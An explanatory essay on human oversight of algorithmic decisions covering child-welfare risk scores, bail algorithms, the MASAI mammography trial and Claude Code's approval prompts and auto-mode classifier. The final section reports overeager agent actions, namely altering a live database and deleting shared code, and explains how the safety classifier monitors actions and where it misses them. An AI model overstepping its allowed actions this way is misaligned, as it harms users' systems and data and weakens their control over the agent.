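For more than a year after the launch, some of the tool's database queries wrongly returned zeros, so the screen sometimes showed a score that was too low or too high. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, used this fault to test whether workers followed the score, which would be unethical to test by deliberately showing wrong scores in real cases of suspected neglect. They recalculated the scores that workers should have seen and compared them with the decisions in 11,802 reports on which workers had a choice.

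The researchers first checked whether workers used the tool. After the launch, workers still screened in about 45% of reports, probably because the county investigates as many as it has staff for, but they chose different ones. Among reports whose correct score called for the mandatory flag, the share screened in rose from 58% to 71%.

The main test compares reports that had similar displayed scores but different correct scores. If workers had followed only the displayed score, they would have screened in these reports for investigation equally often, regardless of the correct score. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they screened in almost 60% of those that should have shown a higher score and around 30% of the rest. When the correct score would have triggered the mandatory flag, the displayed score made hardly any difference to the decision.

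Workers were worse at catching scores that were too high. They screened in these reports for investigation less often only when the displayed score was in the highest band. They screened in 66% of all reports that the tool flagged as mandatory, and still screened in 57% of those it flagged by mistake.

Investigators' findings give some independent support to the workers' judgment. In the band from 11 to 15, investigators opened a case in more than half of the underrated reports that workers had screened in, compared with 15% of the others.

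But the study measures workers against the score the model would have produced from correct data, and the workers could read that data themselves. It therefore shows that people can catch a data error when they have another source to check. It does not show that they can improve on a model that works properly. Most of the errors were also small.

De-Arteaga and colleagues also could not determine which features of the job helped. They suggest it mattered that workers still had access to the full records and had learned to screen calls before the score was introduced. They also wonder whether an explanation next to the score would have exposed the fault or persuaded workers to stop looking.

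*Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* found that less experienced hotline workers' decisions were closer to the scores than those of senior workers who had made such decisions before the tool arrived. This doesn't prove that the newer workers decide worse, but it suggests that as senior staff leave, the county could lose the skill that protected it from the fault, much as Bainbridge predicted for process operators.

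### Two comparisons of the racial gap

To estimate how Black and white families would have fared if the score alone had decided, Cheng and colleagues compared the workers' decisions with a hypothetical rule that would screen in every report with a score of 15 or more, the range the tool labels high risk. At first they found that the gap between the screen-in rates for Black and white children was 20 percentage points under the rule and 9 points under the workers. The county then sent them better data, and Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues repeated the calculations in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (2022). The table gives the corrected figures, which count a child once for each report.

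| How the decision is made | Black children screened in | White children screened in | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| Rule: score of 15 or more | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |
| Rule: mandatory flag only | 32.5% | 20.8% | 11.7 |

The rule with a threshold of 15 is an imperfect comparison because, on the corrected figures, it would also have led to many more investigations than the workers opened. A rule that followed only the mandatory flag (last row) would have led to far fewer investigations, and its gap would still have been wider than the workers'. The finding therefore doesn't depend on the choice of 15.

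To find out how workers had narrowed the gap, the researchers watched and interviewed nine caseworkers and four supervisors in 2021. Six of the caseworkers and three of the supervisors thought that the tool overestimated risk for families with long histories of contact with public agencies and underestimated it for families with little. One worker dismissed a ten-year-old prison term as irrelevant to the family's present situation, according to GroupLens's 2022 summary of the research. A supervisor called the smaller gap "not the intention, just the outcome." Black families in the county have more contact with public agencies on average, so a worker who discounts old records will tend to narrow the racial gap even if she never thinks about race.

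Five caseworkers did consider race, because they believed that people report Black families too readily. Others described overrides unrelated to race. A family with many earlier reports and more than 50 uses of public mental-health services scored 20, but the caseworker wanted to screen the report out because the child was already in custody. In another case, the tool recommended screening out a report that a mother had allegedly withheld her daughter's psychiatric medicine. The caseworker planned to screen it in because the allegation was serious and someone had made a similar one before.

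These interviews took place at least three years after the decisions in the data, and the researchers showed the workers figures on the racial gap before asking how they had worked with the tool. Some of the workers' explanations may therefore be reconstructions. The cases the researchers watched are better evidence, but there were only a few.

The comparison also leaves out the county's actual choice, which was between workers with the tool and workers without it. Rittenhouse and colleagues object that the tool was never meant to run alone. Using reports from 2010 to 2019, they estimate that before the tool was introduced, reports involving Black children were 10.9 percentage points more likely to lead to an investigation than reports involving white children. The tool reduced this gap by 3.3 points. The reduction was largest among reports with the highest scores, at 6 points, or 65% of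 the earlier gap in that group.

The two results are compatible, because workers using the score produced less disparity than the score alone would have, and less than workers had produced without it. However, the results suggest different lessons about discretion. Most of the improvement that Rittenhouse and colleagues found came from reports that the county required a supervisor's approval to screen out. They also found less variation between individual workers after 2016, so the tool may have mainly restrained the workers whose decisions were most unequal.

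Two of the three researchers, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, were on the team that designed the tool, which is a reason to replicate the study. The overall gap partly returned in later years, although the reduction among high-scoring reports lasted.

### Criticism, replies and current use

Critics object more to the tool's data than to how it calculates the score. Public agencies keep more records on people who use public services, so the tool has more data on poor families than on rich ones. One caseworker said that families with private insurance go to private therapists, whose notes never reach the county's data warehouse. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) adds that families already suffer from heavy surveillance and arbitrary decisions, and that these biases become part of the model.

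The county replied that receiving public benefits was associated with a lower score for 45% of families. A supervisor pointed out to Cheng and colleagues that records of public mental-health care or arrests could still raise a poor family's score. The second version of the tool, introduced in late 2018, no longer used public benefits as a predictor.

The county's broader defence is that the tool supports professional judgment without replacing it. It also cites an ethical review by Tim Dare and Eileen Gambrill, who found the tool appropriate, particularly because it was more accurate than earlier approaches. But according to Cheng and colleagues, the county's own impact evaluation found that accuracy improved for children screened in and may have slightly worsened for children screened out.

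In January 2023, the Associated Press article *Child welfare algorithm faces Justice Department scrutiny* reported that the US Justice Department had been examining the tool over possible discrimination against families with disabilities. The inquiry had produced no public findings by July 2026, according to *The Number That Knocks* (2026) by the PMC Intelligence Desk, a group that campaigns against such scores. That article also describes a $6 million federal programme to fund pilots of predictive tools in other child-welfare agencies. Allegheny County still presents its tool as part of its screening process.

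### Bail judges who override

Judges in many American courts also see a risk score when they decide which defendants to release before trial. An algorithm estimates how likely each defendant is to commit an offence or miss a court date. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied judges in one US city and found that 90% of them did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Most of these judges made overrides that were no better than random. The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness.

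Overrides can also widen racial gaps. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research by Alex Albright on bail in Kentucky, where judges overrode low and moderate risk ratings more often for Black defendants than for white ones.

More pressure on judges doesn't seem to help. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Pretrial misconduct hardly changed during that period, and the judges resumed their earlier behavior shortly after the election.

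The judges may have been protecting themselves from blame. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright separates the effect of a recommendation from the effect of the underlying prediction, and finds that lenient recommendations made lenient decisions 30–40% more common in marginal cases. Her explanation is that a recommendation changes what a judge risks by making a decision. A judge who releases someone on an algorithm's advice can cite that advice if the release goes badly. An Allegheny supervisor who screens out a flagged report gives up that protection.

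A second reviewer does not always help either. *Risk Assessment as Policy* examines an immigration-detention tool that stopped recommending release in June 2017. Officers became only slightly more likely to override its recommendations to detain, and their supervisors became more likely to overrule the officers' decisions to release. In Allegheny, by contrast, caseworkers and supervisors discussed doubtful reports across their cubicles, which may have corrected some individual biases.

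### Judging an override when the alternative is unseen

A researcher can't say that a judge's override was wrong without knowing what would have happened otherwise. If a judge detains a man whom the algorithm would have released, nobody can see whether he would have come to court. The researcher can't simply use the released defendants to estimate what the detained ones would have done, because the judge chose whom to release.

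Researchers can get around this when cases are assigned to judges at random. Suppose two judges each receive 100 defendants this way. The lenient judge releases 90, of whom 18 get into trouble, and the strict judge releases 70, of whom 10 do. If the strict judge detains everyone the lenient judge would, plus 20 more, those 20 account for the difference of eight, a rate of 40%. The researcher then takes the lenient judge's 90 released defendants, whose outcomes are all known, and finds the 20 with the highest risk scores. If 12 of those 20 got into trouble, the algorithm would have chosen the extra 20 people to detain better than the strict judge did.

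The example works only if the two judges receive similar sorts of defendants and the strict judge would detain everyone the lenient one detains. Angelova and colleagues use more elaborate methods, but any such comparison needs similar assumptions.

Rittenhouse and colleagues compared Black and white children with the same potential for future maltreatment, measured by whether a child left at home entered foster care within six months. The racial gap between these children fell from about 9 or 10 points before the tool to between 6 and 7 afterwards. The researchers could calculate only a range because Allegheny County doesn't appear to assign reports to call workers at random.

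Two kinds of apparent mistake also became less common. Cases in which workers screened out a report and the child was removed from home within six months fell by 22% for white children and 11% for Black children. Investigations that confirmed no allegation fell by 18% for both groups. These measures are imperfect, since an investigation can help a family even if it confirms nothing.

The difficulty is most serious when researchers ask whether workers or the score are more accurate. Cheng and colleagues counted a decision to investigate as correct if the child was removed within two years or reported again within two months. But they had to judge the hypothetical rule by what happened after the workers' real decisions. If a worker screened out a child whom the rule would have screened in, the county was less likely to remove that child because nobody had investigated. That makes the rule seem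 mistaken even if an investigator would have found good grounds for removal. The same child was also more likely to be reported again, which makes the rule seem correct.

The answer also changed when the data were corrected. In the original data, the rule was correct for 51.0% of children and the workers for 46.5%. In the corrected data, the workers were slightly ahead, at 50.4% to 48.4%. Stapleton and colleagues concluded that neither the rule nor the workers could be called more accurate.

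*Better Together* (2025) reports a trial that avoids part of the problem. Grimon and Mills gave child-protection workers outside Allegheny County access to a similar score for some cases, chosen at random. According to Rittenhouse and colleagues, access to the score reduced the number of children who went to hospital with injuries. This outcome can be observed whether or not anyone has investigated the family, because hospitals record injuries either way. The trial tests whether giving workers a score helps, but it can't show whether a particular override was right.

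### What a useful override draws on

The results for the hotline workers and the bail judges don't contradict each other, because the two groups faced different tests. The workers could catch a broken database query and still do worse than the repaired model in their other overrides. An override improves a prediction only if the person has a relevant fact that the model lacks or has wrong, and gives it roughly the right weight. The caseworker who knew that the child was in custody had such a fact. A worker who raises her estimate because of a parent's old arrest may just be counting the arrest twice, since the model has already used the arrest record.

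An override can also be justified when the worker is responding to a concern the model doesn't predict. A dental infection may call for an investigation this week even if the child will almost certainly never enter foster care. That override would look like a mistake in any study that uses removal as its measure, so researchers need to know why the worker made it. The county already requires supervisors to document their reasons when they override a mandatory flag. Sorting those overrides by reason and then tracking what happened to the children would help separate useful overrides from arbitrary ones.

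## Reading mammograms with AI in the Swedish MASAI trial

Hotline workers in Allegheny County treat the risk score as advice on a decision they have to make anyway. In a Swedish breast-screening trial, Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI), the AI's score also determined whether one radiologist or two would examine a woman's X-rays. Radiologists still decided whether to call her back for further tests.

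### From two readers to one

Sweden invites women aged 40 to 74 to a mammogram every 18 to 24 months, and screening finds a cancer in about five of every 1,000 women. In standard double reading, two radiologists look at each examination and either clear the woman or recall her. They can send a difficult case to a consensus meeting, where two radiologists decide together. In the region that hosted the trial, the second radiologist can see what the first one concluded. The German programme instead requires two independent readings, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*.

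Many countries are short of breast radiologists, and the second reading finds few extra cancers for the time it takes. The trial's first report, *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues), cites a meta-analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading, or about one for every 2,300 extra readings. Two radiologists still miss some cancers, which doctors then diagnose before the next screening. These interval cancers tend to be more aggressive than the ones found at screening. When researchers re-examine the earlier mammogram, they find highly suspicious signs in 20–30% of cases.

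MASAI used Transpara 1.7, a program from the Dutch company ScreenPoint Medical, which gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The program flagged roughly the top 1% as extra high risk, and radiologists had instructions to recall women in this group unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. For scores of 8 and above, the program could also mark suspicious areas on the image. The radiologists saw the risk score from the start, but they had to read the images before turning on the marks.

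The software therefore took over deciding which women got a second reader. It also sorted the examinations into separate worklists so that radiologists could read the most suspicious images first. But it could not recall or clear a woman. No result came out until a radiologist had read the images, which puts the radiologist in the loop. A single reader who had doubts could still involve a colleague by asking for a consensus meeting.

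The arrangement depends on how well the score separates women with cancer from women without it. The table shows the figures for the women in the AI group in Lång and colleagues' first report.

| AI score | Examinations | Radiologists | Cancers found | Examinations per cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | One | 6 | About 5,000 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | One | 30 | 212 |
| 10, not flagged | 2,385 | Two | 72 | 33 |
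| 10, extra high risk | 490 | Two | 136 | 4 |

A second reader would have had very few cancers to find among the examinations scored 1 to 7. Reading them is also monotonous. A radiologist who read only these examinations, at 5,000 a year, would find about one cancer a year, and would have the same trouble staying attentive as someone approving a coding agent's routine actions.

### Results from 2023 to 2026

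Between April 2021 and December 2022, a computer randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported reading or standard double reading. Only 172 women declined to take part. The women didn't know which group they were in, but the 16 radiologists did. Before each session, a radiologist rolled a die to decide which group's images to read.

The first report, published in 2023, was a safety check on about 80,000 women. The researchers could have stopped the trial if single reading had cut detection to three cancers per 1,000 women. Radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI support and 5.1 without it, a difference just short of statistical significance (p = 0.052).

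The difference grew when all the women were included. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.0 in the control group, an increase of 29% (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%). The rate of false positives (women recalled who turned out not to have cancer) was almost the same in both groups. Radiologists did 44% fewer readings in the AI group.

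The trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which took two more years of follow-up to count. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and Josefsson, 2026) reported 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group.

For a town that screens 10,000 women, the trial's results work out as follows, with rounding:

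| Per 10,000 women | Double reading | AI-supported reading |
|---|---|---|
| Readings by radiologists | 20,700 | 11,500 |
| Women recalled | 194 | 209 |
| Cancers found | 50 | 64 |
| False positives | 145 | 146 |
| Interval cancers | 18 | 15 |

Under double reading, the town's radiologists read all 10,000 examinations twice and do about 740 more readings in consensus meetings. With AI support, they read all 10,000 once, about 720 again because the software scored them 10, and about 70 again because it failed to score them. They also do about 760 readings in consensus meetings. At 50 examinations an hour, the speed Lång and colleagues assume, AI support saves about 184 hours of a radiologist's time. With it, the radiologists also find 14 more cancers and recall one more healthy woman.

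The difference in interval cancers is less certain. There were 82 in the AI group and 93 in the control group, a 12% difference that is compatible with anything from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. The researchers aimed to rule out an increase of more than 20%, and they did. But ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026), which reproduces the journal's press text, presents the 12% difference as an established reduction. An expert panel's position paper, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, correctly calls the difference nonsignificant.

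Sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the sum of those and the interval cancers. It was 80.5% in the AI group and 73.8% in the control group (p = 0.031). The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening and only 11 fewer interval cancers, so most of the improvement comes from the additional cancers found. If all 76 had been about to cause symptoms, interval cancers should have fallen by much more than 11. Chance aside, most of the 76 would probably have gone undetected until the next screening or longer.

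Finding such a cancer early can spare a woman harsher treatment, but some cancers would never have harmed her, and finding those is overdiagnosis. Hernström and colleagues found signs of both. The AI group had 16 triple-negative cancers, an aggressive type, compared with six in the control group, and there was no increase in the mildest cancers still confined to the milk ducts. However, the largest increase among invasive cancers was in those of the lowest grade, with 100 in the AI group and 67 in the control group. The next round of screening should help settle the question, because radiologists should find fewer cancers in the AI group if the software mostly brought diagnoses forward.

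### What the radiologists added

No group in the trial had its mammograms read by the software alone, so the trial can't show how much the radiologists contributed. It also tested the sorting, the scores and the marks together, so it can't show which of them led to the detection of the additional cancers.

The best evidence that radiologists contributed comes from the women the AI flagged as extra high risk. In the first report, radiologists recalled only 189 of these 490 women, and 136 of those recalled had cancer. They cleared the other 301, despite instructions to recall all but the obvious false alarms. If they had followed every flag, recalls in the AI group would have risen by 35%, from 861 to 1,162. Hernström and colleagues conclude that the final decision should stay with radiologists, who kept the false-positive rate low.

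But some of those overrides may have been mistakes. In the retrospective study *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading of mammograms*, Transpara 1.7 gave its top score of 10 to 45% of the examinations that preceded an interval cancer. In those cases, radiologists had cleared a woman whom the software ranked as high risk. The newer version 2.1 gave a 10 to more of the cancers that radiologists had found (93.5%, up from 87.1%), but did no better on interval cancers. Judging the overrides in MASAI would require knowing how many women had an interval cancer after radiologists cleared them despite an extra-high-risk flag.

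Lång told Allegretto, in *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*, that her team is running the same software on the control group's images, which may provide some of the missing comparison. The researchers can then compare how radiologists with and without AI support handled women with similar scores, and see how many cancers found by two unaided radiologists would have received a low score.

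The trial has other limits. All the readings took place at one centre, the mammograms came from one make of X-ray machine, and 14 of the 16 radiologists had more than five years' experience. Swedish radiologists also recall few women by international standards. The trial didn't measure deaths from breast cancer, although Lång told Live Science in *'A second set of eyes'* that the interval cancer rate is a very good stand-in for them. Many Swedish regions have started using AI support anyway, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

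### Sorting compared with advice

Giving radiologists a prediction and letting them decide how to use it has a worse record. In an experiment by Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz (2023), professional radiologists read chest X-rays with and without AI predictions. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), which re-analyses their data, reports that the predictions did not improve the radiologists' performance on average. One reason was automation neglect, the tendency to give a machine's output too little weight, which is the opposite of automation bias.

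Similarly disappointing results appear in many fields. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. The experiments predate current AI models and cover many kinds of system, from medical classifiers to programs that spot fake hotel reviews. Each experiment measured people alone, the AI system alone and the two together.

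Vaccaro and colleagues compared such different tasks using Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by how widely the scores vary. On average, people with AI support did worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23, a small effect), but much better than people alone (g = 0.64).

The average hides large differences. When people were better than the AI system, the combination beat both (g = 0.46), but when the AI system was better, adding a person made its results worse (g = −0.54). One experiment used the same design for three tasks, including these two:

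| Accuracy | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task can also tell when to trust themselves over the AI. Combinations performed worse on decisions, where people chose from fixed options (g = −0.27), and better on tasks such as writing or making images (g = 0.19), though that gain on its own could be due to chance. Showing people the AI system's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference.

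MASAI doesn't contradict these results, because it compared radiologists with AI support to radiologists without it. Most of the combinations in the meta-analysis also did better than people alone. Lång and colleagues cite retrospective studies in which AI systems read mammograms about as well as breast radiologists, or better. If that was true of Transpara, the MASAI result could resemble the one for hotel reviews, where the combination did better than people alone but worse than the AI alone. Ruling this out would require a comparison with Transpara alone.

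The contrast with Agarwal and colleagues' experiment is more informative, because their radiologists did no better on average with AI even compared with working alone. One explanation is that the sorting in MASAI worked whether or not a radiologist believed the score. If she ignored a score of 10, a second radiologist would still read the examination. In more than 95% of the systems in the meta-analysis, by contrast, a person considered the AI system's output and made the final decision. Only three experiments divided the task between the person and the AI system in advance. Their average effect was positive (g = 0.22), but with so few experiments it could easily be due to chance.

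However, sorting explains the saved readings better than it explains the additional cancers, because someone still had to notice each cancer and recall the woman. Hernström and colleagues cite a Spanish study of 11,998 women in which two radiologists read every examination with AI support. On ordinary mammograms, the detection rate was 8.1 cancers per 1,000, up from 5.7 among similar women screened earlier. The increase was similar to MASAI's for women of the same age, but it came with more recalls and saved no readings. This suggests that scores and marks can help radiologists find cancers even when the software doesn't sort the work.

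Lång and colleagues designed their procedure to use the bias that AI advice introduces. Radiologists who know that one in 14 women in a group has cancer will look harder and recall more readily, while those who know the figure is one in 5,000 will be slower to recall a healthy woman. Other researchers have tried to prevent this bias. In the ScreenTrustCAD study, described in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, two radiologists read the mammograms without seeing the AI results. The software acted as a third reader and could send an examination to the consensus meeting even if neither radiologist had flagged it.

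Two prospective studies, one in Sweden and one in Hungary, combined AI with a single reader in other ways and increased cancer detection by only 4–5% over double reading. Hernström and colleagues think the difference from MASAI may be due to the software or to how the radiologists used it. A trial could separate these explanations by giving the same radiologists the same software, once to sort the work and once only as advice.

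Practice may also matter. MASAI's radiologists used the system for 20 months and learned which of the women they recalled had cancer. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists in an American hospital system as it introduced software that flags blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the software's positive findings at first and 12% by the second year. The number of scans each radiologist read per month nearly doubled, and patient mortality didn't change.

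The radiologists may have learned that the software was usually right, or they may have stopped checking. Agreement rates would look the same either way. Some radiologists still rejected half the positive findings while others accepted nearly all, so at least some were probably trusting the software too much or too little.

### Whether doctors lose skill

Radiologists can catch the software's mistakes only if they can still read a mammogram without it. Lång and colleagues warn that doctors may rely too much on AI support once studies show it to be safe. The best evidence on this comes from colonoscopy, where software can mark possible polyps on the live image as a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera. A common measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer.

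Researchers in Poland compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after the doctors had been using it regularly. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, reports that the detection rate in these unaided examinations fell by about a fifth, from 28.4% to 22.4%. The drop alarmed many doctors when the Polish study appeared in 2025.

The study was observational, so it can't show that AI caused the decline. The patients may have changed between the two periods, or the doctors may have been busier in the second. The study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, and a similar fall in their detection rate would have pointed to another cause. It also covers only the period soon after the doctors started using the software, and they might have recovered after working without it for longer.

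A Norwegian trial tested how doctors perform after AI software is taken away. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after they used GI Genius, a polyp detector sold by Medtronic. The researchers counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

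| Polyp of 5 mm or more found | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The software helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. Afterwards they seemed to keep part of the gain, but that remaining gain disappeared when Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for which doctor had done each colonoscopy. The experienced doctors' performance didn't change significantly at any point. The trial therefore found neither learning nor loss of skill.

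The Norwegian study doesn't refute the Polish one, though. The confidence interval for the experienced doctors is still consistent with a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish fall, although the two studies counted different growths. Three of the inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase, too few to tell us much. All the Norwegian doctors also went through the phases in the same order, and there was no comparison group.

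Trainees who start out with AI have no earlier skill to lose. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that doctors trained with a polyp detector did better in their later colonoscopies than doctors trained conventionally. But the study was retrospective and included only six doctors.

MASAI gives a rough hint about how AI support affects radiologists' skill, because random assignment had them read about half the mammograms without it. Subtracting the first report's figures from the final ones gives the results for roughly the last quarter of the women. Among these, radiologists found about 7.2 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 4.6 without it, compared with 6.1 and 5.1 earlier. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists had become better at working with the software. The lower figure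 for unaided reading could mean that they had become worse without it, but it is based on only 59 cancers, and chance could easily explain the drop. A clinic that uses AI for every woman will have no unaided readings to compare, so it would need to schedule some to find out whether its radiologists are losing skill.

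## Approving a coding agent's actions in Claude Code

A radiologist in the MASAI trial made one decision about each woman's images. A programmer who supervises a coding agent may make dozens or hundreds of smaller decisions a day, most of them about whether the agent may run a single command. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reads and edits files on a programmer's computer and runs commands there, some of which affect other machines. Until August 2026, it asked by default for permission before running a command or changing a file.

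### One task from instruction to review

Suppose a developer at an online shop notices that the checkout sometimes charges sales tax twice. She tells Claude Code in one sentence to fix it. Claude Code searches the code, which needs no permission because reading changes nothing, and proposes a plan to correct the tax function, write a test for it, and recalculate past orders. She rejects the last step because the shop has already sent invoices for those orders, and Claude Code proposes a shorter plan.

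When Claude Code starts requesting permission, she approves a file edit, a test run, the installation of a testing package and another test run. The ninth prompt is for a command meant to reset the test database. The command looks like the earlier ones, but a settings file contains the address of the shop's live database, so approving it would erase the order history.

At the end, she reads the changed lines of code, sees that the tests pass and accepts the work. She could still undo any of the edits, but she couldn't recover the orders without a backup.

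The example is invented, but Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes similar incidents inside the company. In one, the model tried to change the structure of a live database. In another, it misread an instruction and deleted shared copies of code. Anthropic calls this behaviour overeager because the model was trying to complete the task but went further than the user intended.

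Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) describes how people and Claude divided the work in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. A typical session had about four rounds of instruction and work, and each instruction led to an average of around ten actions and 2,400 words of output. An AI classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed them to the person or to Claude. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of those about how to do it. Developers answering permission prompts are therefore judging the part of the work that they have mostly handed over to Claude.

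### Approved prompts and rejected plans

Users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of plans, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic takes the high approval rate as a sign that many people approve prompts without reading them. The rate alone doesn't show that, because a careful developer would also approve 97% of prompts if 97% of the commands were harmless.

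The rejected plans show that users are willing to refuse, but they may do so for reasons other than danger. The shop developer turned down part of hers because of the invoices. She knew what she wanted, the plan was in ordinary language, and changing it took one sentence. A permission prompt, by contrast, interrupts her work, and she may need to know the whole system to see what the command would do.

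Many users arrange to see fewer prompts, and the 97% covers only the prompts they still see. As of June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule that let certain commands run without a prompt. Some 62% had at some point turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks turned off.

### An experiment with 1,053 planted commands

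Auto mode replaces most approval prompts with an automated check. Actions that only read files go ahead, as do edits inside the project folder. An AI classifier, separate from the model doing the work, judges the rest. It first makes a quick yes-or-no decision, with instructions to block if in doubt. It then reasons through only the actions it flagged. Anthropic lets the classifier see the user's messages and the proposed actions but not Claude's explanations, so that Claude can't persuade it to approve an action.

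To compare this classifier with people, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. They worked on code in a test environment and answered permission prompts. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text shown in the prompt was changed, so nothing dangerous ran. The testers knew they were being evaluated but didn't know what was being measured.

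The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while the classifier stopped 937 (89%). The classifier stopped 800 commands that the testers approved and let through six that the testers stopped.

| | Classifier stopped it | Classifier let it through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the testers and the classifier would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for the classifier alone, raising the share stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers caught only six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, or about 5%. If their mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have caught about 16, and a number as low as six would rarely occur by chance. Some of the commands probably looked harmless to both.

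Human review could also have made the result much worse. If the testers had been able to overrule the classifier and had approved the same commands, only 143 would have been stopped. A developer would probably look harder at a command that software had already flagged, as MASAI's radiologists were expected to do with high-scoring images, but the experiment did not test this.

The testers also did worse in longer sessions. They stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. The testers' decline fits approval fatigue, but each tester saw only one planted command, so the figures compare different people. Those who got through 50 prompts may have been clicking faster from the start.

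Testers approved five out of six dangerous commands early in a session, which fatigue also can't explain. Some may have brought the habit of clicking "approve" from their jobs. Others may not have recognised the danger, which would be a lack of epistemic access.

They also had little reason to care what happened to the test environment, since the code wasn't theirs, and they didn't know the project from daily use. The shop developer could lose her own orders and may remember which database is live, so she would probably do better, though the experiment can't show how much. The vendor also ran the study for Anthropic, which makes the classifier and had a commercial interest in the result.

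The comparison is also limited because it counted only dangerous commands, so a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. In Anthropic's earlier test on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions, its classifier wrongly blocked 0.4%, which suggests that it doesn't succeed by blocking everything.

People do stop real dangerous actions. The same tests included 52 real overeager actions, some of which Anthropic had collected because an employee refused them. The classifier missed 17% of the 52, or about nine. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised that the action was dangerous but misjudged whether the user had agreed to it. For example, a developer who asks Claude to tidy up a set of changes may not have meant to let it overwrite the project's shared history. If she reviews the action herself, she doesn't have to guess what she meant,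 as the classifier does. Anthropic accepts that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. An AI model found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This supports the experiment, but the evidence is weaker than it looks because users chose their own mode, perhaps according to the task, and the safety systems may flag different kinds of session in each mode.

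### The new default

On August 7, 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in Claude Code. From August 14, new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode unless the user had chosen another default. Enterprise customers and people using Claude through the API or a cloud provider still had to turn it on. Anthropic planned to change their default within about a month, after administrators had time to review it.

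On October 22, Anthropic extended the change beyond coding, announcing that auto mode would become the default the following week for new sessions in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans. It would email Enterprise administrators before their organisations' default changed. But the results Anthropic published in August came only from Claude Code.

By default, Claude Code now keeps working while a developer is away, instead of waiting for her at its next approval prompt. This moves her from in the loop to on the loop without her having to choose it, although she can switch back. If the classifier blocks an action, Claude usually looks for a safer alternative or asks her. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval.

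This makes the final review more important. Nuro, one of the companies already using auto mode, runs AI agents overnight and has them return finished work for review in the morning. Anthropic still recommends that people personally check high-stakes changes to live systems.

### What experienced users do

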